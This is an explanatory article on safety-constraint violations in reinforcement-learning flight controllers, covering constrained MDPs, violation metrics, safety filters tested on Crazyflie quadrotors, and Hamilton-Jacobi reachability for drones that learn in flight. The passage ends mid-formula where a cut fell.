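# Constraint violations in flight reinforcement learning: during training and after deployment

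## Safety while learning and safety after learning

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Engineers use it to produce flight controllers for aircraft ranging from palm-sized quadrotors to fighter jets. Trial and error is risky in flight because an error can be a stall or a collision.

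A learning controller can break its safety limits during training or after deployment. These are separate problems, since a controller that hits the ground thousands of times in a simulator may still fly well for years in service. Training without an incident also doesn't guarantee safe flight, and the controller may fail the first time it meets gusty wind.

Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network at Turkish Aerospace to steer the Hürjet jet trainer away from terrain. The network is the policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into control commands. It receives a 16-by-16 grid of distances to the ground ahead, altimeter readings and the aircraft's own motion, and outputs aileron and elevator commands. Each episode is one simulated flight that starts with the jet pointed at ground 750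 to 2,000 meters away. The reward is the flight's score, which loses 250 points for hitting terrain and 250 for exceeding the −2 g limit. A perfect flight earns at most 250.

Exploration means trying actions whose results are not yet known. An untrained policy has no data on which control movements save the aircraft, so it tries many, and some of them fly the simulated jet into a hillside. The 250-point penalty then makes those movements less likely. These crashes are part of how the method works, and because they are simulated, they use only computing time.

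### Typical flight limits

Engineers often write a flight limit as a function h of the aircraft's state that is at or above zero while the aircraft is within the limit. For an altitude floor, h is the current altitude minus the minimum altitude. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used this form in flights of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. They set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, limited the load factor (the g-force that the pilot feels) to between 0.2 and 4 g, and added a geofence, a boundary on the map that the jet should not cross. Several limits can be combined into one by taking the smallest h, because if the smallest is at or above zero, every limit holds. The flights involved no reinforcement learning. A human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits while software corrected the commands.

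Angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, must be limited because too large an angle stalls the wing. A larger angle also produces more lift and so a higher load factor, measured in g. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) therefore sets the limit at the stricter of two angles, the stall angle and the angle at which the load factor reaches its maximum. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), a simulated F-18 loses 1,000 points whenever it leaves its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can safely operate.

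Separation limits concern the distance to other aircraft, and counts of their violations are comparable only if they use the same threshold. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) counts any pass within 100 meters horizontally as a near mid-air collision between small drones. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) uses three terms: a conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum distance, a loss of separation is an actual breach, and a near mid-air collision is the most severe event.

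### Average limits and hard limits

The simplest way to teach a limit is to penalize violations in the reward, as in the Hürjet example. But a penalty only discourages crashes and doesn't rule them out. A policy that earned the full 250 points on 98 flights out of 100 and lost 250 by crashing on the other two would still average 240. Whether training removes those two crashes depends on how much reward the policy would lose elsewhere by avoiding them.

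The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) separates the two aims. It is the standard formal problem for safe reinforcement learning, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject is its usual reference. In the notation of Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the task is to find a policy π that

maximizes J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

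s_t is the aircraft's state at time step t, and a_t is the command at that step. The function r gives the reward, and c gives the cost, for example 1 for every second below the altitude floor. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count a little less. E is an average over everything random in the flight, such as gusts and starting positions. The second line sets d as the cost limit, which a policy must meet no matter how much reward it earns.

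The budget applies to an average, so single flights may exceed it. If a crash has a cost of 1, d is 0.001, and we ignore γ, a policy that crashes on one flight in every thousand meets the constraint exactly. An average also doesn't distinguish frequent mild violations from rare severe ones. If the budget is one second below the floor per flight, a policy can meet it by spending one second below the floor on every flight, or by spending a minute below it on one flight in sixty and none on the others.

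A hard constraint has to hold at every moment of every flight. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write it as a requirement that the cost stay under its threshold at each time step with probability 1. They note that policies under such constraints usually earn less reward because they have to keep further from danger. A constraint on average cost is equivalent to a hard constraint only when its budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means that violations have probability zero. With any larger budget, a policy can satisfy the average constraint and still commit violations on some flights.

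How well a hard constraint works also depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. On the VISTA, the software clamped the commanded load factor to the permitted range, but the measured load factor still went outside it by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had modeled the controls' response as a simple lag, and the real response was more complicated. They point out that a safety margin on the command would have prevented the overshoot.

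The type of constraint is closely related to when an algorithm is safe. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by interaction under an average limit on total cost, and only one has a guarantee that covers training as well as the finished policy. Seven of the eight algorithms they list under a fixed limit at every step have such a guarantee. A likely reason is that software can check a per-step limit at each command but can calculate an average over many flights only after those flights.

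### Counting violations in training and in deployment

A training run produces a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, and so on up to the last, π_K. If each flies one episode, a natural measure of training violations is

V_train = Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d), summed over k from 1 to K.

The max(0, …) keeps cautious policies from cancelling the violations of unsafe ones. Without it, a policy that stays under the budget adds a negative number to the sum. Suppose the budget is 5 seconds below the altitude floor, and over 1,000 episodes the policies alternate between 0 seconds and 10 seconds. The signed sum is 500 × (−5) + 500 × 5 = 0, even though half the episodes exceeded the budget. The sum of positive parts is 500 × 5 = 2,500 seconds.

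Efroni and colleagues named this problem "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). It arises in many popular algorithms that put a penalty weight on the constrained quantity, raising the weight when the current policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. A high weight produces an overly conservative policy, so the weight falls and the next policies exceed the limit again. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues ran a standard algorithm of this type on small randomly generated problems. Its average error shrank, but individual policies kept swinging across the limit with no sign of stopping.

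Their own version damps the swings, and they proved that its positive-part sum grows no faster than about K^0.93, where K is the number of episodes. This is slower than K, so the average violation per episode tends to zero, but ignoring constants, the bound on that average has only fallen by about half after 20,000 episodes. The algorithm did better than the bound in their simulations.

A training run can also be judged by its largest violation and by how much of it stays under the limit, two measures used in the documentation of OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method that adjusts the penalty for violations during training, does badly on both because its constraint costs oscillate so much.

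Deployment violations need a different formula, because only one policy matters and the dynamics may have changed. Let J_c(π, f) be the average cost of policy π under dynamics f. The deployment cost is J_c(π_K, f_real), the cost of the last policy on the real aircraft in real air. A training log from a simulator gives J_c(π_K, f_sim). The two are equal only if the simulator accurately models everything that affects the cost. The difference in behavior between simulator and aircraft is called the sim-to-real gap.

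### A worked example

Suppose a training run lasts 20,000 episodes and the crash rate falls from 3% at the start to 0.1% at the end. The total number of crashes depends on how the rate falls. If it falls linearly, it averages 1.55%, which gives about 310 crashes, about 228 of them in the first half. If it falls by a constant proportion per episode, so that most of the improvement comes early, it averages about 0.85%, which gives about 171 crashes.

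A budget of d = 0.001 crashes per flight allows 20 crashes over 20,000 episodes. The straight-line run had 310, so its V_train is 310 − 20 = 290. Those 290 excess crashes are harmless in a simulator. With small drones, the damage would cost money to repair, and with people on board, even the first excess crash would end the program.

The remaining rate of 0.1% means one crash per thousand flights, so an operator that makes ten flights a day would expect three or four crashes a year. After 310,000 flights, the fixed policy would have crashed as often as the whole training run did. A short trial of 1,000 flights could easily miss the problem, because a policy with this crash rate has a 37% chance of completing them all without a crash.

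If a policy completes n independent trials with no violation, the 95% upper bound on its true violation rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With a true rate p, the chance of n trials without a violation is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Twenty flights without a violation are therefore compatible with a violation rate as high as about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 such flights.

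The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the policy stays the same. Twenty flights on one calm afternoon are closer to one trial than to twenty. The policy changes from episode to episode during training, so a clean stretch of training does not replace testing the finished policy. The 14 VISTA test points were all completed successfully, but treating them as independent random trials would give an upper bound of about 19% on the failure rate. They were deliberate attempts to violate the limits, so they are stronger evidence than that figure suggests. Even so, much of the case for such a system has to rest on analysis rather than the number of flights.

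### How long a violation lasts

Neither a total nor a rate distinguishes one long violation from many short ones. If an aircraft exceeds its angle-of-attack limit for 60 of the 600 time steps in a one-minute flight, those steps could be six one-second excursions, which are bad, or a single six-second excursion, which may be a full stall.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a metric for this, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. The calculation goes as follows:

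1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. For each episode in it, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide by the length of the episode.
3. For each batch of episodes collected between updates of the policy, keep the largest of these values.
4. Keep only the worst share of the batches, such as the worst tenth, and average their values.

In the flight above, the six short excursions give 10/600, or about 0.017, and the single long one gives 60/600, or 0.1.

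Eckel and colleagues tested the metric on simple simulated tasks, none involving flight. In one, a point has to approach a target without entering a forbidden zone. Two algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, had the same cost rate over all of training, 0.11 per step. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer. Although CPO explored more safely by this metric, its final policy was less safe, with an average cost of 8.28 against a limit of 5, compared with 0.01 for WCSAC.

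A low EMCC can mislead, as they acknowledge. A third algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, scored only 0.19 late in training because it had stopped exploring and settled on a short path straight through the zone, which was still unsafe, at a cost of 9 per episode. EMCC also understates aircraft crashes. A crash takes one time step and ends the episode, so EMCC scores it as a single step, and a crash late in a long flight barely affects the score. The metric suits limits that an aircraft can exceed and recover from, such as angle of attack or a soft altitude floor, but crashes need to be counted separately.

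### Four combinations

A controller can be safe or unsafe during training and safe or unsafe after deployment, so there are four possible outcomes. The drone that crashed 11,500 times comes from a real experiment, and the other three entries are hypothetical examples.

| | Safe after learning | Unsafe after learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe during learning** | A quadrotor starts with a cautious hover controller, tries faster maneuvers only where it can still return to hover, and keeps its limits in service. | A policy learns from recordings of routine flights and so breaks nothing. The recordings contain no stalls, and it mishandles the first one it meets. |
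| **Unsafe during learning** | A racing drone hits simulated gates thousands of times and then flies the real course without touching one. | A small drone crashes 11,500 times to gather data, and the finished policy still runs into things within minutes. |

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta carried out the drone experiment at Carnegie Mellon University and reported it in *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017). They flew a cheap commercial drone in random straight lines through 20 indoor spaces until it hit something, over about 40 hours of flight. A neural network then learned to tell camera images taken just before a collision from images taken farther away, and the drone steered toward whatever looked clear. This is self-supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, because the network learned to classify images and received no reward, but the question of constraint violations is the same.

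In six test environments, the finished policy's average flight time before a collision ranged from 47 to 210 seconds, compared with 5 to 44 seconds for a method based on estimated depth. The policy also outlasted human pilots, who saw only the camera image, in two environments. Whether a policy counts as unsafe therefore depends on the limit, and the human pilots also failed to meet a no-collision limit. The project was still reasonable because the drone had a protective hull that was cheap to replace, but the same collision record would be unacceptable for almost any larger aircraft.

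Learning from recordings, or "offline" learning, is the easiest way to avoid training violations. Wachi and colleagues point out that it poses no risk during training because the learner never interacts with the real system. The risk arises at deployment instead, when the policy may encounter states that the recordings did not cover.

### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

No learner can start with no knowledge, explore a real aircraft and never break a limit. Suppose two aircraft respond identically to every command tried so far, but full up-elevator at low speed makes one climb and the other stall. A learner with only its own flight data has the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. Trying the command would stall the second aircraft, while avoiding it would prevent the learner from finding out that the first could climb. Nor can the learner avoid untried commands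 at the first time step, because every command is untried then, including leaving the controls alone.

Müller and colleagues make the same point about CMDPs in general and conclude that, without further assumptions, an algorithm can guarantee safety in most episodes but not in all. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) had earlier noted that under random exploration, the learner has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

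Every method that keeps training violations near zero therefore uses outside knowledge, in the form of a model, a known safe policy or a monitor. A model predicts what an untried command will do. A learner can make its mistakes in a simulator, which is one such model, but Yang (2023) notes in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many real problems lack a simulator of sufficient fidelity. Even an assumption of smoothness is a kind of model. If engineers know how sharply an aircraft's response can change, they can use data from 5 degrees of elevator to help predict the response at 6 degrees. A monitor, also called a safety filter, checks each command before it reaches the controls and replaces it if necessary. It usually relies on a model too.

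A learner with a known safe policy can fall back on it. The algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) runs only the safe policy at first, and uses other policies once its estimates are good enough to show that they are also safe. The early episodes don't improve reward, but they supply data for those estimates.

SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, can switch from the learner to the safe policy within a single episode. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the further cost if the learner took this action and then handed over to the safe policy. If the total is under the budget d, the learner's action goes ahead; otherwise the safe policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the action goes ahead if the predicted further cost is 3 but not if it is 5. As data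 accumulate, the predictions become less pessimistic and the safe policy steps in less often.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this procedure keeps J_c within the budget in every learning episode. They also tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tires. Over five repetitions, the car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The guarantee still applies to an average cost. They name limits on particular states, which for an aircraft would include an altitude floor, as an open problem. The proof also assumes that the fallback policy is safe under every version of the dynamics that the designers consider plausible, so it does not cover an aircraft whose real dynamics fall outside that range.

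## A small quadrotor trained with and without a safety filter

A safety filter can keep violations near zero during training, but it is less clear whether the resulting policy is safe or useful. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied this in *Safety Filtering While Training* with the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized research quadrotor. They trained some policies with a filter and some without, then flew both kinds with the filter on and, in simulation only, also with the filter off.

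### How the filter works

The filter sits between the policy and the motors. At every control step:

1. The policy reads the drone's state x and proposes a command u_π.
2. The filter uses a model of the drone to predict the state that this command would produce.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged. The safe set contains the states from which some available control can keep the drone within its limits indefinitely.
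4. If not, the filter substitutes the nearest command that keeps the drone in the safe set.

Written as an optimization, the filter's task is to

minimize ‖u − u_π‖² over all available commands u

subject to f(x, u) + w ∈ S for every w in W.

Here f is the model's prediction of the next state, S is the safe set, w is the error in the prediction, and W is the range of errors the engineers allowed for. The quantity ‖u − u_π‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the command, which for a quadrotor can be its four rotor thrusts. If the proposed command already meets the condition, the smallest change is zero, so the filter leaves the command as it is.

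Aerospace engineers often call this run-time assurance. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to intervene. A "simplex" design switches to a backup controller when the aircraft is about to become unsafe, as automatic ground collision avoidance systems do. An "active set invariance filter" makes the smallest correction that keeps the aircraft safe, as in the optimization above.

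### An example with an altitude floor

Suppose a drone is descending at speed v toward an altitude floor, and its rotors can decelerate it at a maximum of a = 4 m/s². It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the safe set contains all states in which the drone is at least that far above the floor. At 4 m/s, the stopping distance is 16/8 = 2 m.

The drone is 2.5 m above the floor, and the policy outputs a command to keep descending at 4 m/s. The filter predicts that the drone will be at 2.1 m after 0.1 seconds. This is above the 2 m minimum, so the filter allows the command.

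At the next step the policy proposes the same action. This would put the drone at 1.7 m, too low to stop before the floor, so the filter applies the gentlest braking that leaves the drone able to stop. That braking, about 3 m/s², slows the drone to 3.7 m/s at a height of 1.71 m, exactly its new stopping distance. The drone now has no margin, so if the policy keeps proposing to descend, the filter has to brake at the full 4 m/s² until the drone comes to rest at the floor.

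### The predictive version

The safe set in this example is a single formula, but a real quadrotor has 12 state variables and its safe set is much harder to calculate. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a model predictive safety filter, which doesn't need an explicit description of the whole set. At each step, the filter searches for a short sequence of commands that keeps every predicted state within the limits, with a margin for model error, and ends in a small terminal region where a simple known controller can hold the drone indefinitely. The basic version picks the qualifying sequence whose first command is closest to the policy's. It sends only that first command and repeats the search at the next step. The rest of the sequence is a backup in case the policy's next proposal is unsafe.

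In the main simulation, the filter planned 20 steps ahead at 50 steps per second, or 0.4 seconds. A short plan makes a filter more cautious. The drone in the example could slow its descent by only 1.6 m/s in 0.4 seconds, so if the terminal region required a standstill, the filter would have to block any descent faster than 1.6 m/s, even high above the floor.

### Three changes to training

The simulated drone had to fly a figure eight in 5 seconds. It earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the path, for a maximum of 250. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so perfect tracking would have broken them. The drone also had limits on speed, tilt and rotation rate.

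The policies learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The researchers tested three changes to the standard procedure:

- The filter corrects commands during training as well as afterwards.
- The reward loses α‖u_π − u‖², a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. The weight α sets how much corrections matter.
- Each episode starts from a state in which the filter can find a safe plan. A drone can start within its limits and still be moving too fast to stay there.

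They compared this with standard training, with and without a penalty β for each step that broke a limit. They trained each version five times with different random seeds and tested it from 100 starting points. *Safety Filtering While Training* reports these averages for the simulated drone:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Command changes with filter (lower is smoother) | Training steps that broke a limit |
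|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

The filter nearly eliminated violations during training, leaving them in 0.22% of steps, or about one in 450. These occurred because the researchers had softened the limits, letting the filter exceed them with a penalty when it could find no plan that respected them all. In the final simulated tests with the filter on, no policy broke a limit, whether or not it had trained with the filter.

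Training with the safety filter made a modest difference to tracking. The best filtered policy scored about 7% higher than standard training without a penalty, but only about 2% higher than standard training with β = 0.1. That gap is small compared with the spread of about 14 points across runs and starting points. The α = 1 policy also flew less smoothly than the β = 0.1 policy.

With the filter and all three changes, the policies passed a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer simulated steps than standard training without a penalty. But each step took five times as long to compute, so reaching that score took about twice the computing time. The filter is therefore more useful where flights are expensive, such as in training on a real drone, than in a fast simulator.

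### Why the standard policy flew worse with the filter

Standard training without a penalty produced a policy that scored 222 without the filter and 200 with it. The policy had learned how the drone responds to its commands, and the filter changed that response. Near a limit, a command to move outward no longer moved the drone outward.

The result is often chattering. The policy steers the drone toward the part of the path beyond the limit, and the filter pushes it back. Once the drone is slightly inside, the filter lets the outward command through again and the cycle repeats. Training with the filter exposes the policy to this behavior, and the correction penalty favors earlier turns.

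A better filter can also reduce chattering. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), the same researchers flew a real Crazyflie with a conventional, non-learning controller. Their standard filter made the drone swing back and forth by an average of 16.3 cm near the limits. A version that minimized corrections over ten future steps instead of one reduced the average to 3.6 cm.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that a policy becomes suboptimal when engineers add a filter after training. Relearning the policy in the real environment could take many episodes, so the paper's algorithm relearns it in a model that includes the filter.

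### Results on the real drone

For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new policies in a more detailed simulator that included the Crazyflie's internal software. They added sensor noise and domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical parameters so that the policy works on a range of drones. Each policy then flew the real drone five times with the filter on, tracing a figure eight twice in 15 seconds on each flight.

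On the real drone, a simple penalty for violations gave almost all the benefit in flying quality that training with the safety filter did. The best filtered policy, with α = 1, scored 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for standard training without a penalty. Standard training with a penalty (β = 1) scored 312, and its commands were smoother than those of any filtered policy. The filtered policy with α = 10 came closest in smoothness, with command changes 7% larger, but scored only 306.

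Training violations were also more common in the detailed simulator, probably because the filter's simple model matched the noisy, randomized drone less well. Violations ranged from 2.7% of steps with α = 10 to 11.9% with α = 0.1, compared with 14.3% for standard training with β = 1. All of these violations were in simulation.

The real flights show that the filtered policies could fly a physical drone. The published results for those flights cover tracking and smoothness but include no count of constraint violations, so they don't show how well the drone stayed within its limits.

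### Switching the filter off

Without the filter, every policy in the simulation broke limits, including those trained with it. The α = 1 policy also flew the path much worse. Its score fell from 214 to 31 because it had learned to send commands that worked only after the filter corrected them.

The α = 10 policy scored 210.7 on average with or without the filter, so it typically no longer needed the filter to follow the path, but it still needed the filter to stay within the limits. Its scores without the filter varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50, so some flights were poor despite the average.

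Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) had already looked for this kind of dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. An ablation study removes or changes one component at a time to see what it contributes. They ran the study partly because comparisons in earlier work were weak. When they tried to replicate published results under equal conditions for each method, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

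They compared two algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns only from the current policy's actions, while SAC can reuse older data and puts more weight on exploration. The simulated tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They tested each final policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

They concluded that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. In two dimensions, agents trained using PPO and a filter that predicted whether a backup controller could still recover docked 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. When training penalized interventions, these figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty docked about 90% of the time with or without the filter, and the pendulum agents performed just as well without it. Agents trained in the same way could also differ in how much they needed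 the filter, depending on the random seed.

Agents can depend on a filter to stay within safety limits even if they complete the task about as often without it. In tests of another filter, which checked a predefined safe set, PPO agents trained without a penalty docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke the speed limits on an average of 155 steps per flight, and the flights averaged 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty averaged about one violating step per flight.

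Hamilton and colleagues found that when violations during training were acceptable, ordinary training with a penalty for violations was the most consistently effective method. When they were not, the best choice was to use a safety filter and penalize its interventions. PPO benefited more from the filter than SAC did.

A newer experiment showed the same pattern. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. After training with only a filter, it succeeded 98.8% of the time with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. Adding a reward term that penalized unsafe proposed actions raised success without the filter to 92.7%. A policy trained with neither the filter nor this reward term succeeded 51.4% of the time, more often than the filter-only policy did with its filter off.

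The reward term alone, with no filter in training, gave 91.9%, so most of the improvement in unfiltered safety came from the reward. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. Even at a success rate of 92.7%, the robot failed in about 7% of layouts.

### Part of the environment or part of the policy

A policy comes to depend on a safety filter because the filter hides the differences between bad commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for filters that replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, and compares two ways to include such a filter in training.

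In the first approach, the filter is part of the environment. The learner records the command it proposed and the result, but not whether the filter changed the command. It therefore learns how the drone responds to its proposals when the filter is active. This approach works with any standard algorithm, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used it to train their policies.

In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, so the policy's output is the corrected command. Training requires calculating how a small change in the proposed command would change the corrected one. The policy learns which safe commands earn the most reward in the original, unprotected environment.

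Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same in both formulations. The training updates are also identical for one family of algorithms, which sample commands from a learned distribution and estimate the value of states rather than of commands. The formulations differ for deterministic policies, which always give the same command in the same state.

Both suffer from "action aliasing", where the filter maps many unsafe commands to the same safe one. In the altitude example, the filter required upward acceleration of at least 3 m/s². Proposals of 0, −2 and −4 m/s² would all become 3 m/s² and earn the same reward, so nothing in the training data would indicate that 0 is closer to safe than −4.

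This affects the two formulations differently. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the future reward from each command, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. When the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic would give all three proposals the same value, leaving no direction to follow, though a real critic's errors may happen to leave a useful slope. When the filter is part of the policy, the calculated effect of changing the proposal is exactly zero, because moving it from −2 to −1.9 leaves the corrected command at 3. With several controls, the filter cancels only the part of the change perpendicular to the safety boundary, so the policy can still improve along the boundary.

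The correction penalty solves much of this, because a proposal of −4 is then penalized more than a proposal of 0. Markgraf and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover at a fixed point. With a deterministic algorithm and no penalty, the average return was −49 with the filter in the environment and −66 with it in the policy (closer to zero is better). At the strongest penalty they tried, the return with the filter in the environment improved to −43. With the filter in the policy, a separate critic trained to predict future penalties raised the return to −44, but training took about nine times as long as with the filter in the environment.

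The penalty reduced the filter's interventions per test flight from 194 to 46 when the filter was in the environment, and from 200 to 135 when it was in the policy. The filter was still needed in both cases.

### Does safe training produce a safe policy?

A training run with no violations shows that the policy and filter together stayed within the limits. It does not show whether the policy would do so alone, because the filter replaced its unsafe commands. The number of corrections is more informative about the policy. The hovering policy that needed 194 corrections per flight would have looked perfectly safe if only violations were counted.

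The claim is much stronger when it covers the policy and the filter together. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, considered a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when a command would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. They proved that a learner protected by this filter never breaks a limit during training if every episode starts in the safe set. They also proved that if the learner finds the best policy for the filtered environment, that policy, used with the same filter, earns as much reward as any policy that never breaks a limit.

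The experiments used a simulated car. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback maneuver, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Another filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, which was sometimes wrong, so it let some violations through, though fewer than occurred with either of the unfiltered methods. The first filter had the advantage that a stopped car is safe, whereas many aircraft can't safely stop. A quadrotor can hover until its battery runs low, but an airplane has to keep moving forward, so its fallback must be something like a sustained climb or a circling pattern.

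The obvious way to handle a policy's dependence on the filter is to keep the filter on board. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume that operators will do this, and Oh and colleagues recommend it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. On this view, a low score without the filter is not a defect, because the filter is an essential part of the system.

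This reply is convincing as long as the filter keeps working. A filter needs computing power and accurate measurements of the aircraft's state, and the Crazyflie got its position from a motion-capture system in the laboratory. Yang and colleagues ran their walking humanoid robot without a filter because its state estimates were too noisy and its computing power was limited. If a filter fails in flight, a policy that depends on it can lose control as well as protection. A higher correction penalty reduces the risk of losing control. In the Crazyflie simulation, raising α from 1 to 10 lowered the score by less than 2% with the filter on and preserved most of the tracking performance with it off.

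The filter's model also has to stay accurate. In the altitude example, if a weak battery reduced the drone's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the filter would act too late and the drone would cross the floor at nearly 2 m/s. On the real Crazyflie, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured prediction errors of up to 0.127, about six times the largest in their main simulation. Because there were many outliers, they set the filter's error margin at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations, so the filter's guarantee did not cover the largest errors they had already measured.

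## A quadrotor that learns in flight inside a computed safe region

The Crazyflie policies learned only in simulation, and their filter used an error margin fixed before flight. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) let real quadrotors learn in the air and re-estimated the error margin from flight data. They used two research quadrotors, the Pelican and the lighter Hummingbird, in a room with a motion-capture system.

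The learner controlled only the drone's vertical motion, while a separate onboard controller stabilized its sideways motion, so the state had just two variables, altitude and vertical speed. Altitude was limited by the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 meters. The policy was a small set of feedback gains, which determine how strongly the thrust responds to errors in height and speed. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted these gains during the flight.

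### The safe set as a game

The model of the drone was a single equation:

vertical acceleration = k_T·u + k_0 − 9.8 + d(x)

Here u is the thrust command, from 0 to 1, and 9.8 m/s² is gravity. The researchers measured the constants k_T and k_0 by running the motors with the drone on a scale. The last term, d(x), is the disturbance, which covers every force the rest of the equation omits. It can vary with the state x, for example near the floor.

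Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating a safe set when engineers know only a range for the disturbance. It models flight as a game in which the controller and the disturbance are opposing players. The safe set contains the states from which the controller can keep the drone within its limits under every disturbance in the range. Real gusts are not always the worst case, but a drone that can withstand the worst disturbance in the range can also withstand any milder one.

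The value of the game is

V(x) = min over disturbances, max over controls, of [ the smallest l(x(t)) over all future times t ]

where l is the distance to the nearest limit, here the floor or the ceiling, and is negative beyond it. The disturbance can react to the controller's current command but not to its future ones. V(x) is therefore the closest the drone will come to a limit if both sides play perfectly, and the safe set is all states with V(x) ≥ 0.

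The drone in the earlier altitude-floor example could brake at 4 m/s², so it would stop in 0.5 m from a descent at 2 m/s. If a disturbance could be as large as 1.5 m/s² in either direction, the worst case leaves only 2.5 m/s² of braking, and the drone needs 0.8 m to stop. The state is therefore safe at a height of 1 m, where V is 0.2, but unsafe at 0.7 m, where V is −0.1.

Most systems have no such simple formula, so a computer solves the game on a grid of states:

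1. Set V at each grid point to the distance l.
2. At each point, find the control that does most to raise V, assuming the worst disturbance in the range.
3. If V would still fall, lower the value at that point.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

The result is a lookup table of V and of the best control at each state, which the drone's software can consult almost instantly.

### The switching rule

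The learner can send any command while V(x) > 0. When V(x) reaches zero, the safe control takes over until the drone is back inside the set. This works with any learning algorithm because the rule depends only on the drone's state.

The Crazyflie's filter made the smallest correction that kept the drone safe. Fisac and colleagues instead applied the control that raises V fastest, which near the floor means full thrust. They acknowledge that a smaller correction would be enough if the model were right, but they chose the stronger one to move the drone farther from danger in case the model is wrong.

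### Estimating the disturbance from flight data

A wide disturbance range shrinks the safe set and leaves the learner little room to explore. If the range is too narrow, the computed set includes states from which the drone can crash. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimated the range from flight data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from scattered measurements and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

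Each measurement of the disturbance is the drone's actual acceleration minus the acceleration that the model predicted. If the model predicts 1.0 m/s² upward and the drone accelerates at 0.6, the disturbance is −0.4. From many such measurements, the Gaussian process calculates a mean m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every state. The uncertainty is small near states that the drone has visited and large elsewhere. The new range is

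m(x) − 1.96σ(x) to m(x) + 1.96σ(x),

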